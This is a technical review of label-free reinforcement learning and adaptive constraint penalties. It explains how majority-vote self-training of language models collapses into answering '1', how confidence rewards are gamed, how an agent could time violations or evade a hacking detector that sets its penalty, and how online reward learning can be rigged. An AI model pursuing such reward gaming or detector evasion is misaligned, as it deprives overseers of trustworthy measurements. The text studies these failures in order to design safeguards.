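GRPO uses the group of answers to rescale a reward that usually comes from a checker with access to the right answer. Some methods also use the group to determine the reward itself, without a checker. They treat the most common answer as correct and reward each answer that matches it. R-Zero trains its solver this way.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls its version test-time reinforcement learning because it trains a model on the questions it will be tested on, without the answers.

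1. Sample 64 answers to a question from the current model.
2. Extract the final result from each answer and find the most common one.
3. Keep 32 of the 64 answers. Give each a reward of 1 if its result matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the model with GRPO, as if these rewards came from a checker.
5. Hold a new vote with the updated model at the next step.

The vote is a training statistic because each update changes the model's answers and so the votes that follow.

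### A question with two possible answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 60% of the time. A majority vote over 64 samples then picks the correct answer about 95% of the time, so nearly every update makes it more probable. If the model gives the correct answer only 40% of the time, the vote picks the wrong answer about 95% of the time, and nearly every update makes that answer more probable.

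*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far one round could move the model. If the winning answer stays fixed and a penalty of weight β discourages large changes, training to completion would multiply the odds of that answer by e^(1/β). Real updates raise the odds by less than this. The table assumes that each round doubles them.

| Round | Correct, starting from 60% | Correct, starting from 40% | Average reward in both cases |
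|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 0.86 |
| 3 | 92% | 8% | 0.92 |
| 4 | 96% | 4% | 0.96 |

The reward rises identically in both cases, so the designer can't use it to tell which model is learning the wrong answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1 whether or not that answer is correct.

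With more than two possible answers, the correct one wins the vote if it is more common than any other, even with only 20% of the votes. *Label-free steering* (2026) shows that if the correct answer is the model's most likely one, the chance that the vote misses it falls exponentially with the number of samples. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, more samples make the vote more likely to pick it.

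A model can also earn full reward across many questions without solving any of them. A model that gives its most common answer to each question 70% of the time earns about 0.7 on average. A model that always answers correctly earns a reward of 1, but so does a model that answers "1" to every question, because its answers always agree. GRPO updates neither model, since all the answers in each group earn the same reward.

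### The reported gains

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark. AMC, like AIME, is a mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. The scores, measured before and after training, are the average percentage of individual answers that were correct.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
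| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The improvements in mathematics were large and carried over to benchmarks that the model had not trained on. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored nearly as high when trained on votes as when trained on the true answers to the same problems.

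Some of the gain probably comes from learning to finish an answer in the expected form. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Many of the original answers may have reached the 3,072-token limit before they were finished. He and colleagues also cite research that attributes the early gains from such rewards to learning the right output format.

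### Why wrong votes can still teach

Training on votes is often described as sharpening, meaning it makes a model more likely to say what it already tends to say. He et al. tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of the problems, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. On the other three, the preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

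If training only sharpened the answers to each question separately, the model could do no better than the majority vote of the original model. But on AMC, the average accuracy of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model ended more than 20 points above that level, so something learned on one question must help on others. He et al. found the same effect when they trained their model on six problems, even though the answer with the highest reward was wrong for most of them. After training, the model correctly answered two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

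Zuo and colleagues offer a partial explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answer was initially correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were right. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the most common answer, even when that answer was also wrong, and so they correctly received a reward of 0.

Even when most rewards are right, as in the 92% figure, training can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose that of 64 answers, 11 share one wrong result, 6 are correct and the other 47 are wrong in different ways. The 47 correctly get a reward of 0, so 73% of all rewards are right, but every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer. GRPO then gives the popular wrong answer an advantage of about +2.2 and the correct one about −0.46. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that training can amplify wrong answers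 this way, and its method gives a positive reward only when one answer leads clearly.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a better explanation, based on the whole batch of questions in an update. All questions share the model's parameters, and in a typical batch a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers. Wrong votes that push the model in unrelated directions therefore mostly cancel out and do little harm.

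To check this, they compared updates from different rewards on the same answers. In their measure, 1 means two updates point in the same direction on average, and 0 means they are unrelated. On five models, updates from votes and from true answers scored 1 within the margin of error. On one of these models, reversing 20% of the true rewards at random left the score at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length cut it to 0.29, and reversing 31% that way cut it to −0.13. The score depends more on whether the errors share a direction than on how many there are.

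But training on votes still improved accuracy less than training on true answers. After 20 steps, voting had raised the majority-vote accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while true answers had raised it to 84.5%. The errors also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. These runs were too short to show what happens when errors start to share a direction.

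### Collapse to a constant answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the training for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 mathematics problems from a dataset called DAPO, with 32 answers per problem. At first, accuracy on separate tests rose about as fast as it did with training on true answers. It peaked after roughly 400–600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained on true answers kept slowly improving.

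The reward jumped at about the time accuracy collapsed, and so did a measure of how far the model had moved from its original behaviour. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with a few incoherent words or symbols followed by a boxed "1". The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model could earn it without any reasoning.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model also ended up answering "1" almost every time. Its average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose true answer is 1. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions. It improved for a while, then converged on a single output after 500 steps.

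This collapse can happen without dividing by the standard deviation. Shafayat and colleagues used an update that only compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers.

### Why collapse needs no foresight

The model does not have to plan to make its votes agree. In the two-answer example, let p be the probability of answer A and m the probability that A wins the vote. If the vote is independent of the answer being scored, the average reward is

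J = pm + (1 − p)(1 − m).

With the vote held fixed, the derivative of J with respect to p is 2m − 1. This is the direct part of the full derivative, and a myopic learner follows it. The indirect part, (2p − 1) · dm/dp, comes from p's effect on the vote. Both parts are positive whenever A is the more likely answer. With p = 0.6 and 64 votes, the direct part is about 0.9 and the indirect part is about 0.36.

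Unlike in the A/B example, myopic and far-sighted learners both have an incentive to agree with the most common answer, and the incentive is only stronger for a learner that considers its effect on the vote. An ordinary policy gradient already responds to this incentive, so a designer can't rely on myopia for protection.

This explains why the votes on each question become unanimous, but not why the model gives the same answer to different questions. A likely reason is that raising the probability of "1" on one question also raises it slightly on others. On hard questions, where other answers are scattered, "1" needs only a small lead to win the vote, and each win reinforces it. These errors all push the model toward "1", so they add up across a batch instead of canceling as unrelated errors would.

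The model is gaming its reward, but blind selection alone is enough to produce this.

### Rewards for confidence

Other methods reward the model's confidence, measured from the probabilities it assigns to its own tokens. These rewards need only one answer at a time and apply to tasks whose answers are hard to compare. But they too can rise without any gain in accuracy, and He and colleagues found that different formulas fail in different ways.

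One formula rewards the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of about 0.35 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003. Models trained on this reward learned to write very short answers.

Two others reward low average uncertainty per token, measured as entropy. If 100 tokens have an average entropy of 0.5, adding 400 predictable tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each lowers the average to about 0.11. Models trained on these rewards learned to repeat themselves.

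A fourth reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions for each token are from giving every possible token the same probability. In He and colleagues' comparison, it degraded about as slowly as majority voting. In Rahman and colleagues' longer runs, it led to collapse in every setting they tested.

### How far training without labels can go

He et al. varied four training settings across five rewards, including majority voting, and performance eventually declined in nearly every case. Even when they combined the most stable settings for majority voting, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. This is strong evidence that tuning delays the problem without solving it, though the experiments used one small model.

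The number of training questions made a larger difference. In runs of 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, but those trained on 512 or more did. The smallest set involved the most repetition, with the model going through it 600 times. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model soon gives unanimous answers on a small set, which stops the updates, while a large set keeps supplying questions on which its answers can still become more consistent. A study by He and colleagues even found gains on other tests after training on 32 problems where almost all the initial votes were wrong.

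This helps explain why Zuo and colleagues saw such good results, since AIME has only 30 questions. Their success on small tests is weak evidence that the same method can replace true answers in large-scale training.

The starting model matters too. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only Qwen models specialised in mathematics improved with majority voting.

### Warning signs

He and colleagues propose using the time a model takes to collapse as a test of whether it is worth training. They define the collapse step as the point where fewer than 1% of the vote's rewards match the true ones. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training on true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. They claim that the test needs no true answers, but their definition of the collapse step requires them to compare the vote's rewards with the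 true rewards.

Rahman and colleagues suggest watching how quickly the reward levels off. When trained on eight mathematics problems with rewards based on the true answers, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model came within 1% of its highest reward after 55 steps, while a Qwen mathematics model took 302 steps. Models whose reward levelled off quickly also tended to do badly when rewarded for agreeing with their own most common answer. Many of the Llama model's correct answers came with reasoning that did not support them, which suggests memorisation.

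A sudden rise in agreement during training is a warning sign, especially if the model also moves sharply away from its original behaviour. The simplest check is probably to measure how often the model gives the same answer to different questions, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Entropy is a less reliable guide. It fell when He and colleagues trained a model on votes, but Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote nearly random text before giving the same answer every time.

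### How well the remedies work

Early stopping worked well for Shafayat and colleagues. They held out 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and used the true answers to find the training step where accuracy peaked. Performance on the other tests was close to its best at the same step. Stopping there keeps the early gains, but the model learns less than it would from longer training on true answers.

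Fixed labels address the cause more directly. Shafayat and colleagues stored the original model's most common answer to each question and trained on those answers. The model can't change the stored answers, so answering "1" to everything earns reward only on questions whose stored answer is 1. Training was much more stable and reached about the same performance as when the most common answers were recomputed during training. The model can still learn the original model's mistakes.

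Wilson and colleagues' results are less favourable to this remedy. Stored votes were nearly as accurate as new ones but produced far less of the update that true answers would give. The two results need not conflict, because Wilson and colleagues compared individual updates, while Shafayat and colleagues compared performance after many. A compromise is to let the labels change slowly. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a version of the Co-rewarding method that takes labels from a moving average of the model's past parameters.

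Another version of Co-rewarding rewards agreement between answers to a question and answers to a rephrased version of it. On a mathematics dataset in *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of the votes stayed stable with this method but declined sharply with plain majority voting. The method seems to make collapse harder to reach, but a model that always answers "1" would still earn full reward, because it gives the same answer to the rephrased question.

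Training on easier problems also helped. Shafayat and colleagues used the easiest third of the DAPO problems, judging difficulty either by the original model's accuracy or by how strongly its votes agreed. The second method requires no true answers. Neither run collapsed in three passes through the data, and both performed as well as training on the whole dataset with true answers. The reward quickly settled at about 0.9, which left the model little to gain from further agreement. They acknowledge that longer training could still lead to collapse.

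Rahman and colleagues instead prepared the model before reinforcement learning. After they trained a Llama model on worked reasoning, majority voting brought modest gains. The gains were larger when they first trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training on final solutions without the reasoning did not make majority voting work.

Some remedies use evidence from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers, so a popular wrong answer can lose. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) replaces some of the votes with true answers. This greatly reduced collapse when the researchers chose which votes to replace using a measure that depends on the true answers. The result shows how much well-chosen labels could help, but a designer who doesn't have the true answers may not do as well.

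## Penalties that rise and fall with the measured rate of violations

Rewarding agreement makes a model's answers more uniform, which makes the next vote more one-sided. A designer can also make the feedback push a rising statistic back down. In constrained reinforcement learning, the statistic is how much the agent violates its constraints on average, and the penalty for violating them rises when that average is too high.

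Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, give the example of wear and tear on a robot, which a designer may want to limit but can't always rule out in advance. The goal is the highest reward at which the average cost per episode, J_C, stays at or below a limit d. The training program pays the agent r − λc, where r is the task reward, c is the cost and λ is the penalty per unit of cost. After each batch of episodes it updates the penalty:

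λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d)).

The constant K sets how fast the penalty changes. Mathematicians call λ a Lagrange multiplier, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of constraint violation. Because λ is learned, the designer doesn't have to guess it. The right value depends on how much reward the violations bring, so if every task reward were ten times larger, λ would have to be ten times larger too.

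### Lag and overshoot

Suppose a forbidden shortcut earns the agent a reward of 1 each time, the limit is 5% of episodes, and the agent starts out taking the shortcut in 20% of them. Let K be 0.05 per percentage point. After each update of the penalty λ, training changes the violation rate by 10(1 − λ) percentage points, so the rate rises when λ is below 1 and falls when λ is above 1. Neither λ nor the rate changes when λ is 1 and the rate is 5%.

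The first two columns of results follow the ordinary rule. The last two add a correction explained below.

| Round | Violation rate | λ after update | Rate with correction | λ with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.75 | 20% | 2.25 |
| 2 | 22.5% | 1.63 | 7.5% | 1.13 |
| 3 | 16.3% | 2.19 | 6.3% | 1.06 |
| 4 | 4.4% | 2.16 | 5.6% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 0% | 1.91 | 5.3% | 1.02 |

Under the ordinary rule, violations increase at first because the penalty is still too small. By round 4 the rate is below the limit, but λ is more than twice as large as necessary and falls only slowly. The agent avoids the shortcut completely from round 5 to round 9. By then λ has dropped below 1, and the rate climbs again, reaching 9.7% in round 13.

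This happens because λ adds up past excesses, which engineers call integral control. It keeps growing as long as the rate is above the limit, even if the rate is falling fast, so it peaks just as the rate crosses the limit. Stooke and colleagues show that the combined system behaves like a weight on a spring, which overshoots its resting point. Proofs that the method converges have relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy, which leaves time for many violations before the penalty takes full effect.

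Their remedy is the PID controller, a standard tool in engineering, which sets the penalty from three quantities:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I · I + K_D · D).

I is the running total of the excess, which the program keeps at or above zero, and D is the latest rise in cost. The proportional term, with weight K_P, responds to the current excess and disappears along with it, so it acts like friction on the spring. The table's last two columns add this term with K_P = 0.1, and from round 2 onwards the excess halves every round without overshooting. The derivative term, with weight K_D, responds to rising costs before they reach the limit. It is zero when costs fall, so it never slows an improvement.

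Stooke and colleagues tested the controller in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move towards goals among randomly placed hazards. With the ordinary rule, the violation rate oscillated or overshot its limit in most of the environments. A faster multiplier reduced the oscillations and eventually removed them, but it lowered the task reward because the penalty kept jumping between extremes. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations and kept the task reward high. In all four environments where they compared results with and without this term, it reduced total violations over a wide range of multiplier speeds, with four runs per setting. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in one difficult task.

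Later results are less uniform. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID method and a plain Lagrangian one, even after a lot of tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that PID is fragile because weights that suit one task rarely suit another. Its controller estimates and cancels the disturbance from noise and policy changes. It also tightens the limit gradually from the agent's initial cost down to d. The paper reports up to 74% fewer violations and 67% lower average costs, though a gradual limit tolerates some early violations by design.

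The starting value of the multiplier λ also matters, particularly for an agent that has already trained on recorded data. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) explains that a small initial value can't bring violations down, while a large one stops the agent from exploring actions with high rewards. Its method adapts the PID weights during training, but keeps each between a tenth and ten times its initial value.

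*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, the abrupt jump in λ at the cost limit. If λ has a maximum and the policy stays fixed, the mathematically exact choice of λ is zero below the limit and the maximum above it. The paper's rule instead raises λ smoothly and can start before the agent reaches the limit. It adds the average cost to a second cost average that gives more weight to high-reward episodes, and the penalty starts when the sum exceeds d. If high-reward episodes have the same cost as others, the penalty starts at half the limit. On HASARD, a benchmark in which agents see through a first-person camera, the method beat the human baseline's average reward in 6 of 18 settings while staying within the cost limit, which applies only to the average cost.

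### Controlling drift from a reference model

An early use of a moving penalty in language models limits how far training moves a model from its starting point. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model to score well on a learned estimate of human judgments. Without a restraint, the model would have written incoherent text that scored highly. They therefore subtracted

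β · log[ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

from the reward for answer y to prompt x, where π is the model in training and ρ is the original. The average of this logarithm over the model's answers is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the two models differ.

Runs with the same β ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare, so in some experiments Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to reach a chosen divergence. At each step the program computed the relative error, (KL − target)/target, limited it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 plus a tenth of the result. With a target of 8, a divergence of 12 raises β by 2%, the most one step allows, and a divergence of 7.2 lowers it by 1%. Doubling β takes at least 35 steps. Because β accumulates past errors, this is closer to integral control in Stooke's terms, although Ziegler and colleagues call it a proportional controller.

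This rule aims for a target, not just a ceiling, so when the model drifts too little, the penalty falls until the model drifts more. Some later users also added a ceiling. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control and discarded runs whose final divergence exceeded 20, because in the researchers' experience high values went with repetitive reward hacking.

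### When the average hides the worst cases

A 5% limit permits an agent to violate every time in 5% of situations, and a uniform penalty encourages this. Suppose an agent meets 20 situations equally often, and a violation gains it 10 in one of them and 1 in each of the others. At any penalty λ between 1 and 10, the best policy is to always violate in the first situation and never in the rest. The measured rate is then exactly 5%, so λ does not change.

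A myopic learner reaches the same policy, so no foresight is needed. If the designer cares only about total harm, and that harm is measured correctly, this is the right outcome, because the agent commits violations only where it gains most from them. But if the situations correspond to different people who should all have the same protection, the agent stays within the limit while failing to protect them equally.

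Drift penalties also allow large divergence on a minority of prompts. A model can reach an average divergence of 8 with a divergence of 2 on 90% of prompts and 62 on the rest. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead sets the strength of the penalty separately for each training example.

Averages also hide variation between episodes. The *Saute RL* experiments recorded the following safety costs during training on a task called Car Goal.

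| Method | Mean cost | Exceeded in 10% of episodes | Exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| PID penalty on the average | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Penalty on the worst episodes | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Limit on every episode (Sauté) | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The PID penalty reduced the mean cost by about a third, but the worst 1% of episodes had a higher cost than with no constraint. Sauté is designed to keep almost every episode within the limit. It tracks how much of the permitted cost is left and lets the agent observe that amount. It scored 2.81 on the task itself, close to the PID method's 2.91. These results come from one simulated task, and a strict limit would be harder to meet where the agent can't avoid all accidents.

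Another remedy gives each state its own multiplier, so that good behaviour in one state can't offset violations in another. There are too many states to list, so a neural network has to supply the multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this makes oscillation worse. As the policy changes, the agent visits different states, and the network can lose the penalties it learned for hazardous states that the agent no longer visits. The proposed method adds a quadratic penalty that responds to a violation immediately, before the multiplier has adjusted.

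The limit also applies only to the average over time. Since λ adds up the excesses, the total excess so far can never be more than λ/K. In the worked example, λ stays below 2.2, so the total stays below 44 percentage points, or less than 0.05 points per round over 1,000 rounds. But the average violation rate over the first 13 rounds is 6.5%, and the rate in single rounds goes far higher. *QoS-aware State-Augmented Learnable Algorithm for Wireless Coexistence Parameter Management* (2025) lists among the method's important limitations that it guarantees an acceptable result only as the running time becomes very large.

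### Violating while the penalty is low

A far-sighted learner could also time its violations. In the worked example, suppose λ starts at 0 and the program applies the penalty set after each round to the next one. The agent takes the shortcut in every episode of one round without being penalized. Its 100% violation rate then raises λ to 4.75. If the agent now stops, λ falls by 0.25 per round and returns to 0 after 19 rounds, and the agent can then repeat the cycle. Its average violation rate is exactly 5%, and it is never penalized.

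The agent would earn just as much by taking the shortcut 5% of the time in every round, which would also keep λ at 0. It would prefer bursts if it valued early rewards more than later ones, or if its best opportunities came close together. The designer can discourage bursts by updating λ before training on the batch just measured, as Stooke and colleagues' program does. The 100% round would then carry a penalty of 4.75 per violation, while a steady 5% would still carry none.

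An ordinary policy gradient would not teach an agent to plan such bursts, because λ changes only between updates. A learner that maximises reward across many changes in λ might learn to plan them. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner who assigns a scarce resource, such as computing time, to one of several agents in each round. A price for scarce capacity rises and falls as λ does. An agent that uses less now can lower the price it faces later, much as a worker can hold back to keep a target low.

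In simulated games of 1,000 rounds under the standard method, Q-learning agents learned to overstate how much they valued the resource. Overstating also helps an agent win the resource immediately, so this result doesn't isolate the effect on later prices. But Dai and colleagues report that payments designed to remove the immediate gain from lying were not enough on their own to prevent it.

Their full remedy also occasionally offers the resource to a random agent at a random price, so that agents lose by misreporting. It freezes the price for long blocks of rounds, so an agent must misreport throughout a block to move the next price, and must wait for the benefit. The proof assumes that agents value later rewards less than immediate ones. However, with slower updates, the algorithm takes longer to learn the price. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the loss over a million rounds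 would be about 10,000 instead of 1,000, though a second algorithm that predicts demand recovers most of the difference.

A slow multiplier is less clearly useful against bursts of violations. If K in the worked example were ten times smaller, the agent could violate in every episode for three rounds in a row before λ passed 1. Capping λ limits how far any learner can raise the penalty, but if the agent gains more from a violation than the maximum penalty, it has no reason to stop.

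### When a detector measures the violations

So far, the program has had access to the true cost. Often a detector has to estimate it, and λ then depends on that estimate. If the detector misses some violations, the measured rate can fall because the agent commits fewer violations or because more of them go undetected, and the penalty falls in both cases. Training can make more violations go undetected without the agent planning it.

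In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose a moving penalty of this kind to keep reward hacking below a threshold. They train a network to distinguish a model's answers after reinforcement learning from its answers before, which gives an estimate of the reward the model learned to pursue. They break this estimate into features and flag those that contribute unusually strongly to known examples of hacking. Each answer then gets a hacking score from the flagged features and a clean score from the rest.

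One of their four methods maximises the clean score while keeping the average hacking score below a threshold ε, typically 10–20% of its original level. The multiplier on the hacking penalty rises when the average is above ε and falls when it is below. The table compares this method with two of the others on three kinds of hacking: exploiting a deliberately flawed reward, padding answers, and refusing harmless requests.

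| Training | True reward, flawed-reward test | Win rate against answers of equal length | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.52 | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Clean score only | 4.21 | 63.5% | 10.8% |
| Clean score, fixed penalty | 4.38 | 67.2% | 8.2% |
| Clean score, moving penalty | 4.35 | 68.5% | 8.8% |

Both penalties worked better than ignoring the hacking features. The adaptive penalty did about as well as the fixed one, without anyone having to tune its strength by hand.

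Beigi and colleagues also say that their method guarantees hacking below ε once training converges, but the guarantee covers only the average score from their own detector. That detector gave a hacked answer a higher score than an acceptable one in 86–91% of random pairs, which is good but leaves many mistakes. It also needs roughly 100–500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking, so it may not recognise a kind that nobody anticipated. Even with a perfect detector, a threshold at 10% of the original average would be met if a tenth of the answers scored as high as before and the rest scored zero. The paper does not report how λ changed or whether the final average was below ε.

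The measured improvements are better evidence than the guarantee, because they come from tests that did not set the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues likewise call it "perilous" to judge a model with the same raters whose judgments trained it, since a good result shows only that the model fits those judgments. Their own summarising models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and raters preferred the results even to summaries written by people. The researchers suspect that some raters checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

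The same precaution works for a moving penalty if the designer checks a sample of behaviour with a second measure that never affects λ. If the detector's rate falls and the second measure does not, the agent has probably learned to evade the detector. The check loses its independence if the designer repeatedly uses it to choose between training runs, because those choices form an outer loop that optimizes for the second measure.

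## Reward functions learned while the agent is acting

In the designs described so far, the designer writes a formula in advance, and the agent's record changes how much reward it gets under that formula. In the most general case, the agent's history determines the reward function itself. This can happen when designers can't write down what they want and have the agent learn it from people. If the agent finishes learning before it acts, its actions can't affect what it learns, but if it learns while acting, they can change the answers people give or whom it asks. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses what can then go wrong.

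### From a history to a reward function

The agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each one. The whole sequence is its history, h. The agent does not know which environment it is in, but it starts with a probability for each possible one. A candidate reward function, R, gives a number to every complete history. The learning process is a rule that turns a complete history into a probability for each candidate, P(R | h). The agent then looks for the policy π with the highest value of

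V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(R | h) · R(h),

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over candidates. The history appears in R(h), which measures how well the agent did, and also in P(R | h), which sets the standard for doing well. A policy can therefore get a high value by doing well, or by leading to a candidate under which it is easy to do well.

In the running example, a child asks one of its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. The banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1, because banking is assumed to be the easier way to earn reward. Whether the child can steer the learning depends on what it believes the parents would answer.

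| What the child believes | Learned goal if it asks its mother | Learned goal if it asks its father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Unriggable but influenceable |
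| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the expected outcome of the learning. More exactly, the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by the probability that the agent will end up with each, must be the same for every policy and from every point in the history. In the third row, this average depends on the policy, and the child can secure a reward of 10 by asking its mother.

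A learning process is uninfluenceable if its outcome depends only on facts about the environment. A rule must assign probabilities to the candidate reward functions in each environment, and the agent's history may serve only as evidence about which environment it is in. The process in the second row fails this test. If the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes a banker after asking her and a doctor after asking him, so no fact about the parents settles which goal is right.

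### How the two properties are related

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The proof uses the fact that an agent learning from evidence may expect to become more certain about its environment, but can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. Whatever it plans to do, the average of its possible later probabilities for an environment μ equals its present probability, P(μ). If the environment alone determines the right reward function, and η(μ) is the average candidate in environment μ, then the expected outcome of the learning is Σ P(μ) · η(μ). This expression doesn't depend on the policy, so the agent can't change the expected outcome.

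An unriggable process can still be influenceable. But for any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every history, provided the set of environments is large enough. In the coin-toss case, the child starts with the average of the two reward functions, ½B + ½D. An answer of "banker" adds ½B − ½D, and an answer of "doctor" subtracts it. The construction gives each environment the starting average plus the changes from both parents' answers, including the one the child never hears.

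| Mother's answer | Father's answer | Constructed reward function | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | Banker | 1½B − ½D | 14.5 |
| Banker | Doctor | ½B + ½D | 5.5 |
| Doctor | Banker | ½B + ½D | 5.5 |
| Doctor | Doctor | 1½D − ½B | −3.5 |

If the mother answers "banker", the first two rows are equally likely and their average is B, with a reward of 10. If she answers "doctor", the last two rows average to D, with a reward of 1. The father's unheard answer doesn't affect either average because its two possible effects cancel on average, as they must in an unriggable process. The general proof adds up such changes one action at a time.

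The two processes lead to the same best behaviour, but an unriggable process can still be harmful. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a White win is 50% whether or not it presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does best by pressing the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

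### Choices that are worse under every candidate

A riggable process can lead to stranger behaviour. Suppose the child knows that its mother will answer "banker" and its father will answer "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either reward function.

| Action | Reward as a banker | Reward as a doctor | Reward under the goal it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
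| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both reward functions, but the child asks its mother because this leads to the easier goal. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that it can't happen in an unriggable process, because both actions would lead to the same average reward function and a more favourable goal could not make up for the loss. They also prove that every riggable process would produce such a sacrifice for some choice of candidate reward functions. A riggable process therefore allows an agent to sacrifice reward, but whether the agent does so depends on the reward functions.

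Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas on a small grid with money to the north of the agent's starting position and a stethoscope to the south. The father stood one square to the west, the mother stood two squares to the east, and each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. Collecting the money gave 10 under the banker's reward function, and collecting the stethoscope gave 1 under the doctor's. An agent that had asked neither parent used an equal mixture of the two reward functions. A second, "counterfactual" agent used whatever reward function the mother would have given if asked, and the researchers treated her answer as correct.

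| Possible answers | What the standard agent learned to do | Reward by its own measure | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
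| Parents always agree | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walked to the mother for an answer it could already predict, because the reward would change only once it heard the answer. In the second, it avoided learning the goal, because asking either parent would have replaced a mixture worth about 5 with a goal worth 1. In the third, it asked the father because he was closer, and so followed the wrong goal whenever the parents disagreed.

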